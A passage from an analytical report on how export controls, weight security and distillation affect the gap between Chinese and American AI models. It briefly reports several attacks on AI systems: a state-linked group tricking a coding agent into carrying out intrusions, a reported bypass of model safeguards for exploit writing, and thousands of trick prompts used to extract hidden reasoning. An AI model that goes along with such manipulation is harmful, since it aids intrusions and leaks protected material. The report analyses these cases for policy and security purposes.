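Four times the compute barely helped with programming problems and competition maths, where the models were already close to full marks. It helped a lot with factual knowledge and multi-step tasks, where the American lead over V4-Pro is also larger. We would expect this pattern if a lack of compute were holding DeepSeek back.

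Two results are harder to explain by compute. On Apex, V4-Pro was only 5 points better than V4-Flash but 23 points behind the best American model, so some other American advantage probably explains most of that gap. On factual knowledge, V4-Pro trailed only Gemini. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 (46.2) and GPT-5.4 (45.3), although Anthropic and OpenAI have far more chips than DeepSeek. Compute is therefore one cause of the gap between Chinese and American models, but the test results don't support attributing the whole gap to it.

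### DeepSeek V3 and the benefits of scarcity

Many people drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's success. Like Brookings, Fortune (2026) suggests that export controls may have helped Chinese companies by forcing them to make their models more efficient. The standard example is DeepSeek V3, which the company said it trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's weakened H800 chips for $5.6 million. At 2.8 million chip-hours, the run would have taken about eight weeks.

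The cost works out at $2 per chip-hour, so it covers only renting the chips for the final training run. It leaves out earlier research and trial runs, researchers' salaries and the cost of building a data centre. Comparing it with an American company's total spending on a model is therefore misleading.

The figure for the final run is credible, though. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's number. The paper concludes that V3 followed the usual relationship between a model's size, its data and its training cost. The formulas cannot explain why V3 performed so well for its cost.

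V3 was cheap mainly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many parts ("experts") of which only a few work on each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. DeepSeek also trained it largely with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and processing than the usual 16-bit ones, and reduced traffic between servers by limiting how many each token's data could go to. Links between servers are slower than links within a server even in unrestricted data centres, so an American developer would have had reason to set the same limit, though people often cite such choices as responses to restricted hardware. DeepSeek dropped the limit in V4.

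Most of these ideas did not come from a shortage of chips. Google researchers published large mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls. V4 uses the Muon training method, which Moonshot's founder says doubled how much his company's models learned from each token. Muon came from Keller Jordan and colleagues in 2024, not from a Chinese laboratory short of chips.

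Scarcity probably made Chinese developers work harder on such ideas and adopt them sooner. Lin said that poorer companies have to design their algorithms and computing systems together, while richer ones have little incentive to. Chan thinks efficiency is more central to research in China than in America, "largely out of necessity". DeepSeek has kept finding ways to use less computation. On very long texts, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, even though it is a larger model. Five months after V4, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that a new base model performed on par with V4-Pro's in the company's own tests while using far fewer weights at a time. Z.AI says the new design of GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, lets 750 billion weights match the performance of two to three trillion, according to The Business Times.

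These savings help China catch up only to the extent that American companies can't use them too, and DeepSeek publishes its methods and weights. Some of the savings even help American companies more. V4 stores many of its weights as 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek's researchers say current hardware does the relevant calculations no faster than with 8-bit numbers, though they expect future chips to do them faster. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia's Blackwell chips already get twice the computing power from 4-bit numbers, and China can't legally import them.

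American companies publish far less than Chinese ones, so they gain more from the exchange of ideas. Scarcity could still have helped China overall if Chinese engineers found savings that American companies long ignored because they had plenty of computing power. But DeepSeek's behaviour is evidence against this. It tripled its pretraining compute to give V4 more knowledge, and has since looked for investors to help pay for even larger models.

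### Studies of programmers and companies

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, the study of code-sharing on GitHub, offers some statistical evidence that Chinese developers changed what they did in response to US measures. In the weeks around the measures, the number of copies programmers made of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference was largest around the rules restricting access to advanced chips. The study also reports that after 2022 Chinese research shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them more cheaply.

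Both findings agree with what Lin and Chan say about necessity, but both are only correlations, and tight budgets could have caused the same shift in research. The copies also measure programmers' interest, not the timing of models.

The study's patent findings also show that indirect measures can mislead. US patents hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, but researchers at American companies discuss the models in their papers, so looking only at patents would give the false impression that American business ignores Chinese AI.

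Studies of innovation in the semiconductor industry are even less direct evidence about AI lags. A Chinese chipmaker can file more patents after losing its foreign suppliers and still be unable to make a chip suitable for training a large model. An American chipmaker can maintain its research budget after losing its Chinese customers, but that does not show when Chinese models will catch up. Such studies are useful for judging the cost of the controls and China's prospects in the 2030s. To estimate the lag from them, one would also need to know how many more usable chips the innovation produced, who got them and how much sooner a model came out as a result.

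### Estimates of the delay

Few people have tried to say how much the controls slowed Chinese models, and they mean different things by it.

| Source | Claimed effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers, July 2025 | No serious slowdown in model quality | Similar benchmark scores in both countries |
| Chan, April 2026 | Some slowdown in the near term, no figure | His reading of developers' access to chips |
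| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 late by months | Inference from 36Kr's unnamed insiders |
| The Business Times, November 2026 | GLM-5.5 pushed from late 2026 into early 2027 or later | One unnamed person's forecast |

DeepSeek's estimate that V4-Pro trails the leaders by "approximately 3 to 6 months" doesn't belong in the table because it measures the whole lag in reasoning, whatever the cause. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is also for the total lag, but it is a forecast and depends mostly on distillation becoming harder. Moonshot expects longer gaps between its releases on the assumption that it loses all its foreign computing power, which had not happened by the end of 2026.

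The forecast for GLM-5.5 is specific but not very reliable. Z.AI had planned the release for November, and the person told Reuters that the company then hoped to finish by the end of the year. The new rule on rented chips could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, which implies a delay of up to three months from the rule, and possibly more. But the same person blamed distillation safeguards for part of the earlier delay. The model also has about three trillion weights, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and a model that large could easily be late even without U.S. restrictions.

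A calculation from computing power is more informative than any of these, though it depends on rough assumptions. The controls and Beijing's reaction to them seem to have halved the computing power inside China. By the formula, halving a follower's computing power adds about three months to its lag, or two if methods improve faster. Renting chips abroad may have raised the Chinese total by 60%. If developers would not have rented abroad without the controls, this would leave them with four-fifths of the computing power they would otherwise have had, and the delay would fall to one month. At the other extreme, if the controls cut the total to a third and rented chips did not help, the delay would be about five months.

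One to three months seems the best estimate of the lag that having less computing power causes for Chinese developers in general. The estimate could be too low if the shortage also prevents them from testing new methods. If they adopted each method two months later as a result, their lag would grow by nearly another month. Yao expects Chinese teams to reproduce a proven method within a few months, which suggests that such delays are not very long.

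The estimate fits the evidence from developers better than either extreme. Miller was right that the controls had not opened a dramatic gap by mid-2025, but a delay of a month or two would have been far too small to see in the benchmark scores he used. Claims that the controls have set China back by years are much harder to defend. Even Lin's ratio of between 10 and 100 would give a total lag of 10 to 20 months by the formula if methods spread immediately, and most estimates of the actual lag are below ten months. Lin was also comparing all American computing power with China's, and export controls don't account for the whole difference.

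If the November 2026 rule eventually cuts off all the rented chips and nothing replaces them, Chinese developers would lose three-eighths of their computing power. That would add about two more months to their lag, mostly after 2026, because any model affected by the loss would take months to train.

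## Protection of model weights

Chip controls work slowly, by leaving a follower with less computing power each year, but a follower seven months behind could run the leader's newest model within days of stealing its weights. No company or government has publicly confirmed such a theft of a leading closed model, although lesser models have leaked and outsiders have used a restricted one without permission.

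### What a thief gains

A thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use them, according to a RAND (2024) study of weight security that draws on interviews with 32 experts. One is enough chips to run the model, and the other is the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its parts connect. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights file.

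Running one copy of a model takes only a tiny share of China's chips. Mozilla lists a set-up for Kimi K3 with at least 64 chips, and China has the equivalent of a million H100s or more. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop a Chinese laboratory or intelligence agency from using a stolen model for its own work. They would limit how many customers the thief could serve, but the thief may not want to sell the model openly, because the owner could recognise it.

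Stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief the means to train a successor. Suppose a follower trails by seven months and steals the leader's newest model on the day it is finished. The follower's lag drops to almost nothing, but the leader keeps working, so three months later the lag is three months. After seven months, the follower's own research reaches the level of the stolen model, and the lag is back to seven months.

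The theft has given the follower a one-time gain of seven months. Suppose the chance of such a theft is 30% a year and better security would lower it to 10%. These probabilities are invented for the example. Each year of better security then preserves an expected 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 months of the lead.

That figure counts all seven months, although the thief's advantage shrinks every day. During the seven months after the theft, the average lag is 3.5 months instead of seven, which lowers the average over a full year by about two months. By this measure, better security adds only about 0.4 months to the average lag. The larger number is more relevant to how early a rival gets a dangerous model, and the smaller one to how close the race is at a typical moment.

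Both numbers leave out some lasting benefits to the thief. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. A thief could also use the model to produce training data for its own models, without the limits that paying customers face. The stolen model might also be one the leader has not yet released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so a thief who took the weights during that time would have had a better model than any of Anthropic's customers had.

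### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
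| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, which the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good security practice, applied without gaps. At SL3 a company keeps the weights in a few closely watched places, gives few employees access and requires them to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. At SL4 the hardware itself limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. This helps because the files are so large. Copying Kimi K3's weights, which are about 1.56 terabytes, over a connection limited to one megabit a second would take 144 days. A model's answers are much smaller, so a company can set a fairly tight limit and still serve customers. But it can't serve them if it cuts the model off from the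 internet altogether, which rules out some of the strongest protections.

SL3 would not be enough to prevent Chinese catch-up by theft, since a state could order or assist the theft. Stopping a state requires SL4 if the theft is one of its many operations, and SL5 if the state is determined. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first version of a detailed standard for the highest level, assumes such attackers have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. The upper levels are the least certain, because RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about the strongest ones.

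The leading developers' security levels are hard to determine. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate because the companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". The standard that Anthropic applied until February 2026 roughly matched SL3 and covered part of SL4, but it did not cover protection against states that targeted Anthropic specifically. A published standard also describes only what a company intends to do, and outsiders can seldom check whether the company has done it.

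AI is making each level harder to maintain. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing 80 to 90% of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, and broke into a few of them. The group is not known to have taken any model weights. Its tools were unsophisticated, and AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software. Mainly, AI lets one group attempt many more break-ins at low cost, which should hurt poorly protected companies first.

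### Known leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it shared only with approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked through a customer with early access. According to RAND, at least one of these models, and arguably both, ranked among the most capable of its time, and the leaks were irreversible.

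Neither case shows much about how well OpenAI, Anthropic or Google protect their weights. Meta and Mistral had already given the weights to outsiders, so one careless or disloyal recipient was enough to spread them. The leading closed developers mostly let outsiders use their models without giving them the weights.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the systems that join them into supercomputers. The files did not contain a leading model's weights, but the case shows that an employee could take a large amount of secret material from a rich company with a good reputation for security. Experts at RAND were so worried about insiders because of this kind of risk.

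The most serious known case of unauthorised access to a frontier model involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, gained access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model. They were still using it two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), had no indication that the activity had gone further.

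The word "leaked" in the headline is misleading, because the group used the model where it was hosted and reportedly did not take the weights. Anthropic could end that kind of access once it found out, which would not be possible if the weights had been copied. Still, two weeks is long enough to collect many answers that a developer could use for training.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, concluded that if a random chat group had got in, the model had "already been breached by China". He offered no direct evidence. He argued more convincingly that a leak of access was almost inevitable, because Anthropic had given about 40 companies access and thousands of people could therefore probably use the model. Far fewer people need access to the weights.

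In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, Alper reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the autumn of 2026. He asked about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and about their defences. Khanna warned that a theft could erase the American lead with a single click. That is true of the lead on the stolen model, but the thief would fall behind again. Alper notes that few weight thefts are known, but there are many reports of Chinese companies training on American models' outputs.

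The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years, and a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet because the news could alarm customers and investors. OpenAI had a lesser breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into an online forum where its staff discussed their technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the company told its employees and board that April but not the public, because no customer or partner data was stolen and the hacker seemed to be an individual without government ties. The public learned of the breach from press reports the following year.

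### Research ideas leak in other ways

A company can lock away the files that contain a model's weights, but its research methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend RAND's five levels to research ideas, point out that someone can pass on a valuable idea in a few lines of code or a short conversation. An employee who talks too freely at a conference can therefore do as much damage as a hacker. The team lists 44 ways for attackers to obtain ideas, and the experts it consulted considered those that rely on people rather than hacking highly feasible for every kind of attacker.

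The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the work so that few people know a whole method. At the two highest levels, researchers might have to work in isolated buildings, undergo government-style background checks and accept limits on travel and communication. These measures would probably slow research, so a leader could lose some of the time it had gained through secrecy. Protecting weights causes less of a slowdown because most researchers can work without being able to copy them.

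Many ideas spread legitimately through papers and staff who change jobs, and even perfect protection of model weights would not prevent this. Anyone who moves between rivals, as Yao Shunyu did from OpenAI to Tencent, brings experience of what tends to work, even without revealing any secrets.

Leaked ideas could shorten a follower's average lag more than stolen weights would. By the formula given earlier, if methods improve 3x a year, getting new methods half a year late adds about two and a half months to the lag. Leaks that removed this delay would shorten the lag by that amount for as long as they continued. In the invented example, where weights have a 30% chance of being stolen each year, theft would shorten the average lag by only about 0.6 months.

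Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that stolen ideas could save an adversary years of work. Like the similar estimate for stolen weights, this is probably too high for China's best developers, unless a leading developer had kept secret a major discovery that nobody else was close to making.

### Licences for weights and models

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first rule to require a licence to export model weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, and gave 18 close allies easier terms. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, along with a related provision on technology produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight.

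The government never enforced the licence requirement, so it can't have changed the lag. Enforcement might have reduced the risk of theft slightly, because a company that keeps fewer copies abroad has fewer places to guard.

The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic went further, because it covered use of a model as well as possession of its weights. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including access by Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

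Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown cites reports that an American company had told senior officials of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The bypass could have let users make the models find unknown security holes and write working attack code. If those reports are right, the restrictions were mainly meant to keep foreigners from misusing the models, rather than to prevent theft or slow catch-up.

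The order's legal basis was shaky. Lutnick relied partly on a provision against exports that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave some reason for concern about those services, but says that requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on that ground is unprecedented. The Commerce Department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other government agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

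Lutnick lifted the order in stages. On 26 June he removed the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and Anthropic's foreign employees could use that model again. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, he withdrew it for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

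An 18-day interruption could hardly have had a visible effect on Chinese catch-up, and the order did not protect the weights against theft. A longer interruption could have harmed the leader by keeping some of Anthropic's own researchers from using its best models. The episode may also have affected how companies release models. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another American developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. If such staged releases become normal, lags measured from public release will understate the American lead even more.

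### Insurance against losing the lead

A stolen model would show up in the lag data only if the thief released it or something clearly built from it. The Chinese models released so far don't look like copies of the best American ones, since they trail by months on broad tests. This is fairly good evidence that no Chinese company has openly sold a stolen frontier model, but it is almost no help in judging whether a government agency is secretly using one.

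The lack of reported thefts since 2023 does not show that security has worked either. With a 10% chance of theft each year, the chance of four years without one is 66%. With a 30% chance, it is 24%. So even if every theft became public, four years without a report would favour the lower risk by less than three to one. If only one theft in five became public, the chances of hearing about none would be 92% and 78%, so the lack of reports would be very weak evidence.

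Weight security is therefore best treated as insurance against a sudden loss of the lead. Its effect on the observed lag can't be estimated from the data, because outsiders can't distinguish a year in which security stopped a theft from a year in which nobody tried. The insurance is worth more when the lead is longer. If the lead were 12 months instead of seven, cutting the yearly risk of theft from 30% to 10% would preserve an expected 2.4 months instead of 1.4. A rival would also have more reason to attempt the theft.

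## How distillation works and how much it shortens catch-up

Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights, but there is a lot of evidence that Chinese companies train on American models' answers. Anthropic says it has traced about 190 million exchanges to these companies since February 2026. Nobody has published a measurement of how many months this saves them, but one to three is a reasonable guess, based on what one model can learn from another's answers.

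### Learning from probabilities or from text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities. Let p_T(v) be the probability the teacher gives to token v at some point in a text, and p_S(v) the student's. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

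**L = −Σ p_T(v) ln p_S(v)**

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a" and the teacher gives 60% to "fever" and 30% to "cough". The student learns from this one example that both words are good continuations and that the first is twice as likely.

An outsider usually can't do this, because commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for what Chinese companies do. They collect text generated by the teacher and train the student to predict it. For each token y in that text, training reduces −ln p_S(y), just as in pretraining on any other text. When the tokens are sampled according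 to the teacher's own probabilities, this quantity averages to L over many samples. In principle, the outsider can learn the same thing from text but needs many more examples.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. American companies now mostly hide or summarise their models' reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on another model's answers with the reasoning removed, which lowered its score on a maths test from 68.4% to 31.4%. Chinese companies have therefore worked hard to get the traces. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of them sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for making Claude reveal its reasoning, and then used the few that worked on a much larger scale.

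In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token the student chose. The student gets corrections for its own typical mistakes, which it would rarely see in a good teacher's writing. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) cites Alibaba's results for its Qwen3 models, in which a student scored 74.4% on a maths competition with this method and 55.0% after training on the teacher's text. The method also took a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning.

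*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compared on-policy distillation with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries each problem several times and learns from its better attempts. Across nine variations, no outside teacher was worth its compute, and the students mostly did worse than with GRPO. The only teacher that worked consistently was a copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO. Students came closer to their teachers when both models had given high probability to the same tokens from the start. Training the student on the teacher's text first should increase that overlap, which may explain Alibaba's better result.

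A Chinese company can't use on-policy distillation with Claude or GPT, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities. The company can use it with its own models or with other companies' open-weight models.

### A stronger model as a grader

In reinforcement learning, something has to score the student's attempts. A program can check a maths answer but can't judge an essay or a website's design, so developers often have another model grade such work against a list of criteria. A follower can use a leader's model for this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek of giving Claude such grading tasks, and Anthropic later accused Z.AI and Xiaomi of the same.

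Grading avoids the problem of hidden reasoning because the follower needs only the score. But it is expensive because a large training run produces a huge number of attempts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that Chinese companies could afford to use the strongest American models as graders throughout training. He also doubts that they would gain much, because model graders are unreliable. He thinks DeepSeek more likely used a small number of Claude's grades to start building its own grader.

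The student must also produce all those attempts itself, on the follower's own chips, and Lambert notes that this accounts for most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A follower can't replace these attempts with text from another model, so distillation saves a company with few chips much less compute at this stage than it does earlier in post-training.

### What students learn and what they don't

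Early attempts at imitation had disappointing results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models mostly learned to copy ChatGPT's style. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the training had hardly improved their scores on tests of ability, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

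*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports that training a base model on fewer than 920 reasoning traces notably improved its reasoning, more than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. The distilled model used far more logical connecting words and more often considered a problem from several angles. So few examples can't have taught it much mathematics. The base model probably already had the knowledge and learned from the examples how to use it.

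In the best-known distillation experiment, DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 samples in January 2025 and trained six smaller open models on them. Epoch AI estimates that the samples total around 4 billion tokens, and compares the results for smaller models of different sizes. AIME is a maths competition, MATH is a set of easier maths problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

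| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest Qwen student got 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA, although R1 has about 20 times as many weights in total. The smallest did nearly as well as R1 on easier maths, but got less than half of R1's score on AIME and about half on GPQA. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek used R1's full probabilities to train the students. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), however, DeepSeek simply trained them on text, which anyone with the traces could do. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what outsiders can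 achieve than Epoch AI assumed.

More recent studies suggest that the gain depends heavily on how good the student already is. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on traces from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. The low starting score suggests that much of the gain came from learning to set out a solution at all. On harder maths problems, the same student reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on bare questions and answers. In *DistillGuard*, an already competent student gained almost nothing from the full outputs of a teacher twice its size. Its maths score fell from 68.4% to 67.8%, its coding score fell by three points and its chat score rose slightly. Both models came from the Qwen family, so the teacher's outputs may have contained little that was new to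 the student.

Small students also seem to reach a ceiling. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a student with 1.7 billion weights that did not match its teacher, a system that called a model several times on each problem, even with different mixtures of data and longer training. A student with 4 billion weights passed the teacher. This ceiling should matter less to Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models have a trillion weights or more. But almost all the published experiments use small students, so they can't show how much a very large and already capable model gains from Claude's answers.

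Distillation transfers broad knowledge poorly because the traces contain only the facts that the questions happened to bring up, whereas pretraining covers a large part of the internet. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) found that training on reasoning helped most with maths and open-ended tasks and did little for general multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI says that OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from larger ones and that they are often worse at recalling facts. DeepSeek increased pretraining to give V4 more knowledge of the world.

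Tool use is easier to copy because it consists largely of habits, such as running tests at the right time or recovering from failed commands. Lambert expects the largest gains in fields that are new to a follower, where a few good examples can give it a starting point for its own reinforcement learning.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* compared students trained on three models' answers to the same questions. The student trained on answers from the little-known AM-Thinking-v1 consistently beat the others, including the one trained on answers from Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B. Lambert reports similar surprises from work on open models. If this holds for large models too, blocking access to the newest American model may harm a follower less than expected.

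A student model can also overtake its teacher, but any gains beyond the teacher's level have to come from its developer's own further training. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic published its first accusations on 23 February 2026 and a longer set in September. It does not sell Claude in China, so the accused companies allegedly got access through resellers that ran thousands of fake accounts.

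| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
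| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |

The February counts total more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 accounts. The September counts total about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic also accused a seventh company, SenseTime, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and said MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company.

When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, it counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September total includes some of the same exchanges and implies more than two million a day for the rest of June and July. Either Alibaba sped up after the accusation or Anthropic missed much of the traffic in its first count.

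In February Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. In an essay about 2028, it called for curbs on distillation and tighter chip controls to secure an American lead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic because it had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded illegally.

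Many of the exchanges were probably never used as training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's replies as the work of its own model, though it kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.AI used most of one batch of three million exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build training environments and do research on model design. That kind of help could speed up a developer's work even if the developer never trained on Claude's output.

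### How much text this is

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Under the same assumption, the alleged September total would be 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens, roughly 100 to 240 times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's set of worked examples for post-training.

This probably overstates the amount of useful text by a wide margin. When a model works through a long coding task, the user's software resends the whole conversation at every step, so a count of all tokens includes the same text many times. If each exchange added only 1,000 new tokens, the September total would be 190 billion, about ten times Olmo 3's set. Alibaba would account for 151 billion of those tokens, DeepSeek for 12 billion and Z.AI for 3.4 billion.

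Even these low figures, apart from Xiaomi's, are close to or above the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for its R1 students. The Chinese companies therefore had enough text for a serious effort, and the number of exchanges beyond that, even in the millions, is a poor measure of the benefit. Lambert says the hard part today is finding good questions, especially ones that come with a working environment for later reinforcement learning. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February as negligible for a model the size of V4. The study with 920 examples shows that small sets can matter, but its student model couldn't yet reason well, whereas DeepSeek's models already could.

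### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made much stronger claims. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy and said it led to "significantly shorter" development times, but did not say how much shorter.

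The agencies' public argument that distillation is the core of the companies' model development is weak. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can put a lot of effort into something that improves its models only slightly, especially if it is cheap. The same companies also spend far more on their own pretraining and reinforcement learning. The agencies may have secret evidence for their claim.

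Some of the details are also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following January. Eight of the 12 models came out after R1, including GPT-5 and all four Claude models. GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) also came out after the period the agencies describe.

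The agencies may have meant later versions, though they don't name any. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and continued the V3 series until V3.2 that December. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could have helped train V3.2, but both came out too late for any version of R1. On the most charitable reading, the agencies grouped a year of DeepSeek's models under two names and got the dates wrong. The list is therefore not evidence for the popular claim that the original R1, released in January 2025, was a copy of American models.

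The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data taken from Claude Fable 5 is also doubtful. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and soon had to switch it off for more than two weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was already discussing K3 on 17 July. Moonshot would therefore have had a few weeks at most, enough to add some examples at the end of training but not to build a model around them. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's own September account of Moonshot's campaign is about Opus, and it describes a different company, Z.AI, as targeting Fable and then giving up.

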